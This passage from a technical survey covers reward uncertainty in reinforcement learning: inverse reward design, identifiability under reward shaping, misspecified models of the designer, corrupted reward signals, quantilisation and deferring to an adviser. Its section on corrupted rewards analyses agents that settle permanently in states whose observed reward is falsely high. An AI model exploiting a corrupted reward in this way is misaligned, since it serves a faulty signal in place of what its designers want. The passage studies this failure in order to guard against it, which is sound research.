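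Transition parameters can matter in the same way, since φ(θ̃,M) depends on how the robot moves in M. Suppose the robot knows that the training world had lava only at the top of a steep slope. If it assumes it could have climbed the slope, its belief that Alice dislikes lava is 0.09. If it then discovers that its wheels can't climb such slopes, the belief returns to 0.50, because no proxy would have taken it to the lava. What the robot learned by driving changed its belief about reward, but only by changing how it interprets the proxy Alice wrote.

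The test world can also provide evidence about the training world. Suppose lava tends to occur across a whole region. Before the robot reads the reward function, finding lava at the test site would raise its probability that there was lava in training from 0.5 to 0.8. After it reads the function, first seeing lava would lower its belief that Alice dislikes lava from 0.35 to 0.22. This conclusion is right if the regional pattern holds, but if Alice trained the robot somewhere else, the robot becomes less careful just as it reaches the hazard.

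### Demonstrations depend on both beliefs

Demonstrations also mix evidence about rewards and transitions, since someone who walks around a forest may dislike it or may expect to get lost in it. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, infer both from the same demonstrations. Leaving out the starting state, the likelihood of a demonstration in their model is

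∏ π(a|s,θ,η_E) × P(s′|s,a,η)

Here η_E is the transitions the expert believes in, and η is the real ones. The policy π gives higher probability to actions with higher long-run value, which depends on both θ and η_E. If the expert knows the real transitions, η_E equals η, and the expert's choices are evidence about transitions as well as rewards. They can also be evidence about actions nobody took, since an expert who avoids a short cut may know it is unreliable.

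The experiment used a simulated expert on a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest. Joint estimation predicted new expert behaviour better than estimating the transitions first and then inferring the reward, and it needed far fewer demonstrations. Its transition estimates were also more accurate, and the advantage carried over to a second map. Herman and colleagues computed single best estimates, not a posterior, and assumed in the test that the expert knew the true transitions, which real people are often mistaken about.

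Joint inference can also fail to separate the two explanations. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that, without a suitable prior or other constraint, a high reward can have the same effect on an expert's choices as an overly optimistic belief about the dynamics. Demonstrations under different dynamics can help. If the walker still avoids the forest after someone has cleared a good path through it, difficulty is no longer a likely explanation. Even when the learner knows the dynamics, several rewards may explain the same behaviour. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), earlier work showed that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different settings can remove this ambiguity. The paper adds algorithms that choose the setting for the next demonstration, with guarantees on how many demonstrations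 they need.

### One proxy for each environment

A designer can also provide several proxies. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, ask for a separate reward function for each training environment, so the designer doesn't have to find one set of weights that works everywhere. They assume that the proxies are independent of each other given the true reward, which lets them multiply the likelihoods:

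p(θ|θ̃₁,…,θ̃_N) ∝ p(θ) × ∏ p(θ̃ᵢ|θ,Mᵢ)

An environment then provides evidence about the trade-off between the terrains it contains, such as dirt and grass in one environment and grass and gravel in another.

Thirty online participants tested the method on grid worlds, and 60 tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to move near a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted the reward weights with sliders until the robot followed a path shown to them. That path came from a hidden true reward, so the researchers could measure regret, the return that the inferred rewards lost in new environments. On average across the two studies, designing a separate reward function for each environment took 51.4% less time than designing one for all of them and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants found it easier. Applying IRD to the single function reduced its regret on the grid worlds, but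 the separate functions still did significantly better.

The gains were smaller over a wider range of grid worlds, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. When every environment contained all five, separate design was about as hard as designing a single function. Ratner and colleagues also found that when few reward functions produce the desired path in an environment, designing for it takes longer but leads to lower regret, because a successful proxy rules out more alternatives. In all of these studies, participants could see the desired path, whereas a real designer has to decide what the robot should do.

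### Asking the designer

A finished proxy shows which training behaviour the designer likes best, but not how she ranks the others. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, her reward function correctly picks a nonstop daytime flight for $7, so she never notices that it lacks a penalty for overnight flights. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stopovers. One would pick a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice would not have written either function herself, but she chooses the one that picks the $8 flight, which shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to her.

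The assistant chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the part due to her random error. It learns little from a question whose answer is unpredictable only because Alice would be guessing. In the long run, it can also learn more from small questions, which offer only a few options. With five reward functions, a faultless designer who names the best one can give only five different answers, while enough pairwise comparisons can distinguish all 120 possible rankings. Small questions also make the normalising constant Z easier to compute, because it sums only over the options offered.

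In tests with a simulated designer, as few as five randomly chosen small questions led to better results in new environments than full IRD. Choosing the questions actively improved the results further. The method could also learn a true reward with interactions between features using only questions about linear rewards. But when the true reward was wrongly assumed to be linear, the posterior became narrow while regret in new environments stayed high. The simulated designer's errors also followed the assumed likelihood exactly, which a real person's errors might not.

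Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that no question of this kind can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, address this by letting the agent propose a new environment. The designer writes or revises a reward function for it, and the agent updates its belief. In the lava example, a robot that knows there was no lava in training could show Alice a world that has some. Assuming she never penalises lava that she doesn't mind, the probability that she adds a penalty is 0.45 under the robot's current belief. If she adds one, the robot becomes certain that she dislikes lava. If she doesn't, its belief that she dislikes lava falls from 0.50 to 0.09.

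They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. With simulated designers, choosing environments by expected information gain led to lower regret than choosing them at random or picking the most crowded roads. One informative environment was a road with only two other cars, where the current proxy caused a crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the researchers' own institution, the method also led to the fewest violations of driving tests, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The agent can only propose environments from a set it is given, so that set has to include the hazards it will meet later.

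### A proxy independent of the environment

IRD's likelihood depends on the training world. Marklund and colleagues instead assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. The two assumptions are compatible if the robot knows the training world and that world has no connection to the one where the robot acts. They conflict in the regional lava example, where the test world held clues about why Alice had left lava out.

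Their main theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes an agent can bring about. Under this assumption, when an agent that already has the proxy discovers what it can achieve, it learns nothing more about the true reward and only becomes better at maximising the proxy.

The theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward:

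information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ v)

V is the lowest average true reward that counts as safe, and v is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary function. KL measures how different two biased coins are when one lands heads with probability V and the other with probability v. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over environments, and p is the largest attainability of any outcome. When p is small, the proxy has to identify many safe outcomes so that the agent can reach at least one.

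If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be vastly larger. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

This estimate depends on how much knowing one outcome's value reveals about the others. The theorem treats the reward of each outcome as a separate random draw. IRD's linear rewards are close to the opposite extreme, since four weights determine the value of every path in the simplest version of Lavaland. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward, but its bound has the same form, and the paper argues that a capable agent's chance of reaching any one group of outcomes would still be tiny. The bound matters a great deal to the difficulty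 of writing a good proxy if human preferences have many independent details, but has little relevance if a few general features capture most of what people care about.

Treating the proxy as evidence does not by itself remove the bound. An agent that maximises its posterior mean reward computes that mean from the designer's input, so the mean can't contain more information about the true reward than that input does. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, a suitably designed proxy with little information can still improve on uninformed behaviour if the agent optimises it only weakly. They also recommend that the agent keep learning about the designer's preferences as it acts, through feedback, questions and the environment.

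The environment can provide such evidence only if it depends on what people want. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) uses an earlier method that relies on this dependence. The method treats the current state of a kitchen as the result of people's past actions there. If a cake is already there when the agent arrives, the agent infers a small positive reward for cakes. The agent has to consider which past actions could have produced the cake, so the likelihood again contains both rewards and transitions.

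### If the designer model is wrong

Alice may not choose reward functions the way IRD assumes. In the lava example, the robot believes that a designer who dislikes lava and has seen it in training forgets to mention it 10% of the time. If Alice forgets half the time, the correct probability that she dislikes lava is 0.33, not 0.09. If her software gave her no way to penalise lava, the correct probability is 0.50.

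*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In the most extreme case, the robot thinks that the person gave the worst possible feedback for the true reward, so it moves its belief strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Mistakes about how people choose can also be serious. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares correct models of several human biases with the standard assumption, also used in IRD, that people choose better options exponentially more often. In both simulated test domains, using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than differences between the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk towards a poor reward nearby because they haven't seen a better one further away. A robot that doesn't model this short-sightedness concludes that they prefer the poor reward.

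More data does not necessarily correct such errors. Suppose Alice writes separate reward functions for five environments with lava and never mentions lava in any of them. If the robot treats these as five independent omissions, its belief that she dislikes lava falls to about 0.00001. But if half of all designers never think about lava, she may be one of them, and the correct probability is still 0.33.

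A general reply is that the model of the designer may only need to be roughly right. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also identify conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so that better models of designers reliably lead to better reward estimates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is simple and does not cover systematic errors. Lowering β makes the robot less confident but doesn't correct those errors.

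Another response is to widen the posterior when sources disagree. If Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake, at least one likelihood is probably wrong, and multiplying the two likelihoods can produce a meaningless posterior. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, instead generates mixtures of the behaviour that each inferred reward would produce, then infers rewards that explain them. It guarantees that following any reward in the new posterior is at least as good, under the true reward, as following the worse of the two original rewards.

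This guarantee offers little protection when both sources are wrong. In one test, an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast. One source strongly favoured cake and the other toast, and both put a small value on pasta. The basic method made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. A broader version allowed that each source might have overrated its favourite food, so it left the flour unused.

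## When experience cannot change the reward belief

When Alice's robot drives over lava, it learns what lava does to its wheels but not whether Alice minds. Its belief about that part of the reward is fixed, because no observation available to the robot can change it. This can happen when the agent receives no evidence about reward, when different reward functions predict the same evidence, or when the reward signal may be corrupted in a way the agent cannot detect. Each cause has its own remedies, but if none is available, the agent has to act on its current belief.

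### No evidence about reward

Imagine the corridor robot without a reward sensor. It observes only states and actions, so with an independent prior, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ,η|data) ∝ p(θ) × p(η) × ∏ P(s′|s,a,η)

Integrating over η turns everything after p(θ) into a constant, so p(θ|data) = p(θ). After a million moves, the robot's estimate of η is very precise, but it still assigns equal probability to the two rooms. The same thing happened in SMAC's practice phase, where the reward decoder was frozen. It also happens in the monitored MDPs where some rewards never appear, provided that the blanks themselves carry no information about the reward.

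The proof also needs the prior to be factorised. If it links rewards to transitions, the belief about reward becomes

p(θ|data) = ∫ p(θ|η) × p(η|data) dη

This belief can change while the robot is still learning η, but not once η is known, which is why the belief in the leaking-pipe example could never rise above 0.8. For the belief to change further, the robot needs an observation whose likelihood depends on θ itself, such as a paid inspection, a demonstration or a designer's proxy.

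### Rival rewards that predict the same data

However much evidence about reward arrives, it cannot separate two candidate reward functions that give it the same likelihood. Bayes' rule scales their probabilities by the same factor, so their combined probability may change, but the odds between them stay where the prior put them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) sorts all reward functions into groups whose members give the data the same likelihood, for several sources of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories. Even unlimited data from a source can identify only the group.

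For demonstrations, the best-known groups come from potential-based shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and change the reward to

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

For example, a person in a hall can either go home, which ends the run, or visit the kitchen first. Their reward is 0 for both entering and leaving the kitchen, and γ is 0.9. If the kitchen has a potential of 10 and everywhere else has 0, the shaped reward is −9 for entering the kitchen and 10 for leaving it. The discounted total for the visit is still −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the person would make the same choices under either reward.

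Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves the general result for an expert who chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)), where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[log Σ exp Q(s′,a′)]

The sum runs over the next actions a′. The proof takes three steps:

1. Add Φ(s) to the value of every action in each state s. The term log Σ exp Q then rises by Φ(s) too.
2. Substitute the new values into the equation. They solve it exactly when the reward is r̃, and the equation has only one solution.
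3. Compare the actions within one state. All their values have risen by the same amount, so the factor exp(Φ(s)) cancels from the choice probabilities.

Kang credits earlier work in economics and machine learning with showing the converse, that two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ by shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and also allows arbitrary changes to the reward in places the expert never reaches.

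This ambiguity is often harmless. Skalse and colleagues test for this by checking whether every reward function in the group leads to the same answer to the question at hand. Shaping is harmless if a robot only has to find the best policy in the building where the person acted, but it can cause mistakes in another building. Suppose the next kitchen has a door that sticks half the time, and the robot uses the shaped reward, which gives 10 for each attempt to leave. Being in the kitchen is then worth 10/(1 − 0.45), or about 18.2, and a visit is worth about 7.4. The robot would go in to push at the door, although the true value of a visit is still 0.

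### What removes the ambiguity

Watching people in different circumstances can distinguish between the candidate rewards. A less patient person, with γ = 0.5, would value the kitchen visit at −9 + 0.5 × 10 = −4 under the shaped reward and at 0 under the original, so they would behave differently under the two. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing two agents with the same reward, but suitably different discount factors or transitions, determines that reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact conditions under which two or more experts are enough. The constant can affect which behavior is best only if the agent can choose how long a run lasts.

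Another solution is to know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In a classic economic model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang shows how to calculate the other rewards when the transitions and discount factor are known. The expert's choice probabilities reveal how much better or worse each action is than the anchor. Because the anchor's reward is known, each state's value then satisfies an equation with no unknown rewards, and the remaining rewards follow from those values. In the kitchen, knowing that leaving has a reward of 0 rules out the reward function that gives it 10.

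Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. But if an analyst sets the anchor's reward to 0 only for convenience, the calculation may return the wrong member of the group. The sticking door would then expose the mistake.

Some machine-learning methods restrict the form of the reward instead. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a potential. Kang shows that this split recovers the reward if the reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and sufficiently connected, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns.

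### A signal that may be corrupted

A faulty sensor can stop the reward belief from changing even though its readings still depend on the true reward. Suppose the corridor robot thinks its sensor is always accurate with probability 0.8 and otherwise always inverted. It starts with even odds that the goal is in room A or room B, enters room A and reads 1. The probability that the goal is in A rises to 0.8. Every later visit to room A gives another 1, whether the sensor is accurate and the goal is in A or the sensor is inverted and the goal is in B. The belief therefore stays at 0.8. Repeated readings average out independent errors, like those of the earlier unreliable sensor, but not an error that is the same in every reading.

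Everitt and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any corruption function is possible. Every environment then has a mirror image, in which each true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption function undoes the change. The agent observes the same thing in both environments, so it behaves the same way.

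Let G be the true return of the agent's policy over t steps in the original environment, and let M and m be the highest and lowest returns possible there. The policy's regret in the original is M − G. In the mirror image, its return is t − G and the best possible return is t − m, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m, which is the largest regret any policy could have in the original environment. Applying this to the environment where M − m is largest shows that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

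A Bayesian agent that gives each environment and its mirror image equal probability expects a true reward of 1/2 in every state, whatever it observes. A prior that favours honest signals avoids this result, but the data can't show whether that preference is justified.

Limiting the corruption does not necessarily help. Everitt and colleagues construct problems in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. A Bayesian agent that tries to maximise the true reward can still settle permanently in a corrupt state. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its regret in the worst environment in the class approaches 0.99 per step, although the agent still does as well as it can on average over its own prior.

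### Observing a reward from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the observed reward is falsely high, the agent has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. For example, a household robot that gets maximum reward in the shower could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

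They prove that the agent can learn the whole reward function in finite expected time if, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- the agent can observe the state's reward from a place known to be free of corruption;
- the agent can observe it from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt.

In the second case the agent takes a majority vote, so if two places are corrupt, it needs at least five observation points. The Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero over time.

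The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward. A sensor that fails in the shower fits this assumption, but a supervisor who is mistaken about showers does not. The supervisor gives the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote would confirm the error. If every place could be corrupt in a consistent way, the no-free-lunch argument would apply again.

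### Planning with the mean reward

When no such source is available, the agent can still plan. The expected return of a fixed policy π is

V(π,θ,η) = Σ γ^t × P(sₜ=s, aₜ=a|π,η) × r(s,a,θ)

summed over all steps, states and actions. The policy and the transitions determine how often the agent collects each reward, and the reward itself enters only as a multiplier. Value is therefore linear in reward, and the average value over the belief about θ equals the value under the average reward, r̄(s,a). Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used this to prove that, with known transitions, the best policy for r̄ also minimises the expected loss compared with knowing the true reward.

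The result also holds for unknown transitions if the reward belief is fixed and independent of η. Nothing the agent observes can then change r̄, so the two averages separate. The agent should solve a BAMDP as it is usually defined, with r̄ as the known reward and a belief about transitions only. Leaving out reward uncertainty does no harm in this case. If the agent might still receive evidence about reward, leaving it out can lead to a worse policy, because getting that evidence is then given no value.

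The same shortcut does not work for transitions. Suppose steps on an unfamiliar surface either always succeed or always fail, and both possibilities are equally likely. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability 0.5, because the first success guarantees the second. A planner that uses the average success rate instead calculates 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It would therefore choose a sure reward of 0.4 over a prize of 1 two steps away, even though trying for the prize is worth 0.5 on average.

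Rewards add up along a path, so replacing an uncertain reward with its mean leaves the expected total unchanged. If a room either always gives a reward of 1 or never does, with equal odds, the expected total over two visits is 1, the same as counting the mean reward of 0.5 twice. Averaging uncertain transition probabilities can give the wrong value because they multiply along a path. The average MDP that Ma and Lee use for planning has this weakness, which their bonus for uncertainty helps to offset.

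### The permanent cost of posterior sampling

PSRL draws a reward function from its belief even when that belief can never improve. Suppose that in every episode an agent chooses between A and B. One of them always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent never observes the reward. It believes with probability 0.7 that A gives the reward of 1. A PSRL agent chooses A in 70% of episodes and B in 30%, so its average reward is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Choosing A every time would give an average of 0.70.

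Now add an option C, which is certain to pay 0.8.

| Strategy | Average reward if A pays | Average reward if B pays | Average over the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| Always C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The mean-reward plan takes C, but PSRL never does, because in every MDP it can draw, either A or B gives a reward of 1 and is better than C. PSRL therefore gets 0.22 less reward per episode than the mean-reward plan, and this gap never shrinks.

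PSRL's expected regret is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 per episode, all of it from reward error. As with the box robot that never inspected, the posterior-sampling identity holds but the reward error does not shrink. The regret theorems assume that visits produce evidence about reward. In Goo and Hong's model, every visit to a state and action yields a fresh reward and next state, and the agent bases its next draw on a history that includes both. Here the number of visits grows, but the history contains no rewards. For one state, two actions and one step per episode, the leading term of their bound is about 141 after 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. PSRL's expected regret with options A and B would be 4,200 over the same number of episodes.

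No other algorithm could meet the bound either. Always choosing A has a regret of 0.30 per episode, and always choosing C has 0.20, since an agent that knew the answer would earn 1. Kosoy (2019) makes a related point in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. Replacing an unseen reward with its expected value given the agent's observations leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but it changes the regret, because the agent used as the benchmark no longer knows the true reward either. In her example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one leading to a good state and the other to a bad one, and its observations are the same in both states. With a discount factor of 0.9 and even odds, every policy has an expected return of 5, compared with 9.5 for an agent that knows which action is good. After the replacement, the benchmark return is also 5, so the regret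 is zero even though the agent does no better than before.

When the reward belief is fixed and independent of the transitions, the agent can repair PSRL by keeping r̄ constant and sampling only the transitions. This reduces the task to an ordinary problem with a known reward, so the regret bound applies again. Regret is then measured against an agent that knows the transitions but is equally unsure of the reward.

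### Caution

Maximising the average return is reasonable if the designer trusts the prior and cares only about averages. Ratner and colleagues planned this way with their combined posterior, but noted that this approach ignores how uncertain the reward is.

A fixed belief makes that uncertainty more serious. In the earlier example, a door leads to a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05, and the alternative is gold worth 0.1. If the agent drew a new door each time, the results would largely average out over 100 runs. But if the same unseen reward lies behind the door on every run, choosing it 100 times gives a total of 100 with probability 0.95 and −1,000 with probability 0.05. Because the agent never sees the reward, it would not notice that it was in the second case.

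A risk-averse planner gives more weight to such outcomes. It could, for example, compare policies by their average return over the worst tenth of the belief. Half of that tenth is the case with −10, so the door scores −4.5 and the planner takes the gold. If it averaged over more than about the worst 61% instead, it would choose the door. Observations can't determine which share to use, so the designer has to decide how much average reward to give up for safety. At the extreme, the minimax rule that Kazemipour and colleagues proposed in 2025 for rewards that never appear considers only the worst possibility.

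Caution can also make a plan score worse than it does under any of the candidate rewards. The planner in Lavaland judged each step by the worst of several sampled rewards. Under that rule, with the original and shaped rewards as the two samples, entering the kitchen scores −9, from the shaped reward, and leaving scores 0, from the original. The visit therefore totals −9, although its total is 0 under either reward alone. Using the mean reward avoids this problem, because averaging the two leaves the total at 0.

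For corrupted signals, Everitt and colleagues suggest quantilisation. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, and stays there. If high rewards are common and at most one state in 1,000 is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret at about 0.06 per step or less, even in the worst case. Choosing at random helps because the state the agent would otherwise prefer might be corrupt. It would not help if the corrupt states were themselves distributed at random. Quantilisation also gives up some reward when the highest reading is genuine, and the bound can be much weaker if the agent has to travel between states to collect reward.

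### Rewards that an experiment can measure

Kosoy instead restricts what the reward may depend on. In an ordinary model, two states can have different rewards even if the agent could never tell them apart, whatever it did. Her "instrumental reward functions" assign rewards to instrumental states. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action, so two situations with the same probabilities must have the same reward. The reward of a random mixture of two instrumental states must also be the corresponding average of their rewards.

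She proves that for every continuous reward function of this kind, the agent can run an experiment that is certain to end and whose average score equals the reward of the state where the experiment began. Running the experiment may lower the agent's reward. In one of her examples, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move wildly and ruins the paperclips. The agent therefore has to check its work occasionally and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time.

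Another example is a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's colour but does not know which metal is heavier, though it can find out by experiment. The designer has fixed the reward function in advance, so the robot is unsure about the reward only because it is unsure how the balls behave. Its belief about reward therefore follows from its belief about transitions, so the proof for a factorised belief does not apply.

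Kosoy also proves a regret bound for a modified version of PSRL. If T = 1/(1−γ) is roughly how far ahead the agent looks, the average regret per step shrinks like T^(−1/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. The total grows like T^(2/3), the same rate as for bandits with a penalty for each query. The bound holds if the agent sees the state, no mistake is irreversible and the experiments have a bounded average length.

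The approach excludes some things a designer may care about. If Alice's dislike of lava never affected anything the robot could observe, no instrumental reward function could include it. Similarly, if the agent receives the same blank observation forever after it is destroyed, every outcome after its destruction is the same instrumental state and has the same reward. A bodyguard robot therefore could not distinguish between a sacrifice that saves its client and one that doesn't. Kosoy also leaves open how to extend a reward written for one model of the world to all instrumental states.

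### Deferring to a person

The agent can resolve its uncertainty about the reward by asking someone who knows the answer. In the example with options A, B and C, a fully reliable adviser raises the agent's average reward from 0.80 to 1. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the agent should choose A when told "A" but still choose C when told "B", because the probability that B gives the reward is only 0.79. Its average reward is then about 0.90, so a single question adds about 0.10 per episode, or 10 over 100 episodes. Asking the same person again adds nothing if they would repeat their mistake.

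Advice can matter even more when a mistake is irreversible, since an agent can't learn about a fatal action by trying it. Kosoy discusses delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent can hand control to an adviser. The agent avoids the traps that the adviser knows about and eventually acts as well as the adviser's beliefs allow, even if the adviser could not work out how to do so alone. Kosoy suggests combining this with instrumental rewards to handle outcomes after the agent's destruction, and considers a regret bound plausible but does not prove one. If the adviser, once in control, acted to shut such an agent down, the agent would help. But the agent also inherits the adviser's blind spots and takes up the adviser's time.

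The agent can also misperceive the person. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that infers a supervisor's preferences from their actions in two states. In the second state, it always sees the supervisor take the action that favours staying there. The supervisor may prefer the second state, or they may be trying to reach the first with an action that works only half the time, while the agent's faulty perception shows the wrong action. The agent's observations would be the same in either case. If it considers faulty perception less likely, it will stay in the second state forever, and if the supervisor wanted the first, its regret is as high as possible. Observing from the first state doesn't help, because the supervisor's actions have no effect there. Everitt and colleagues note that this failure requires a more contrived setup than a corrupted reward does, and they expect agents that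 combine several sources of evidence to be the safest.
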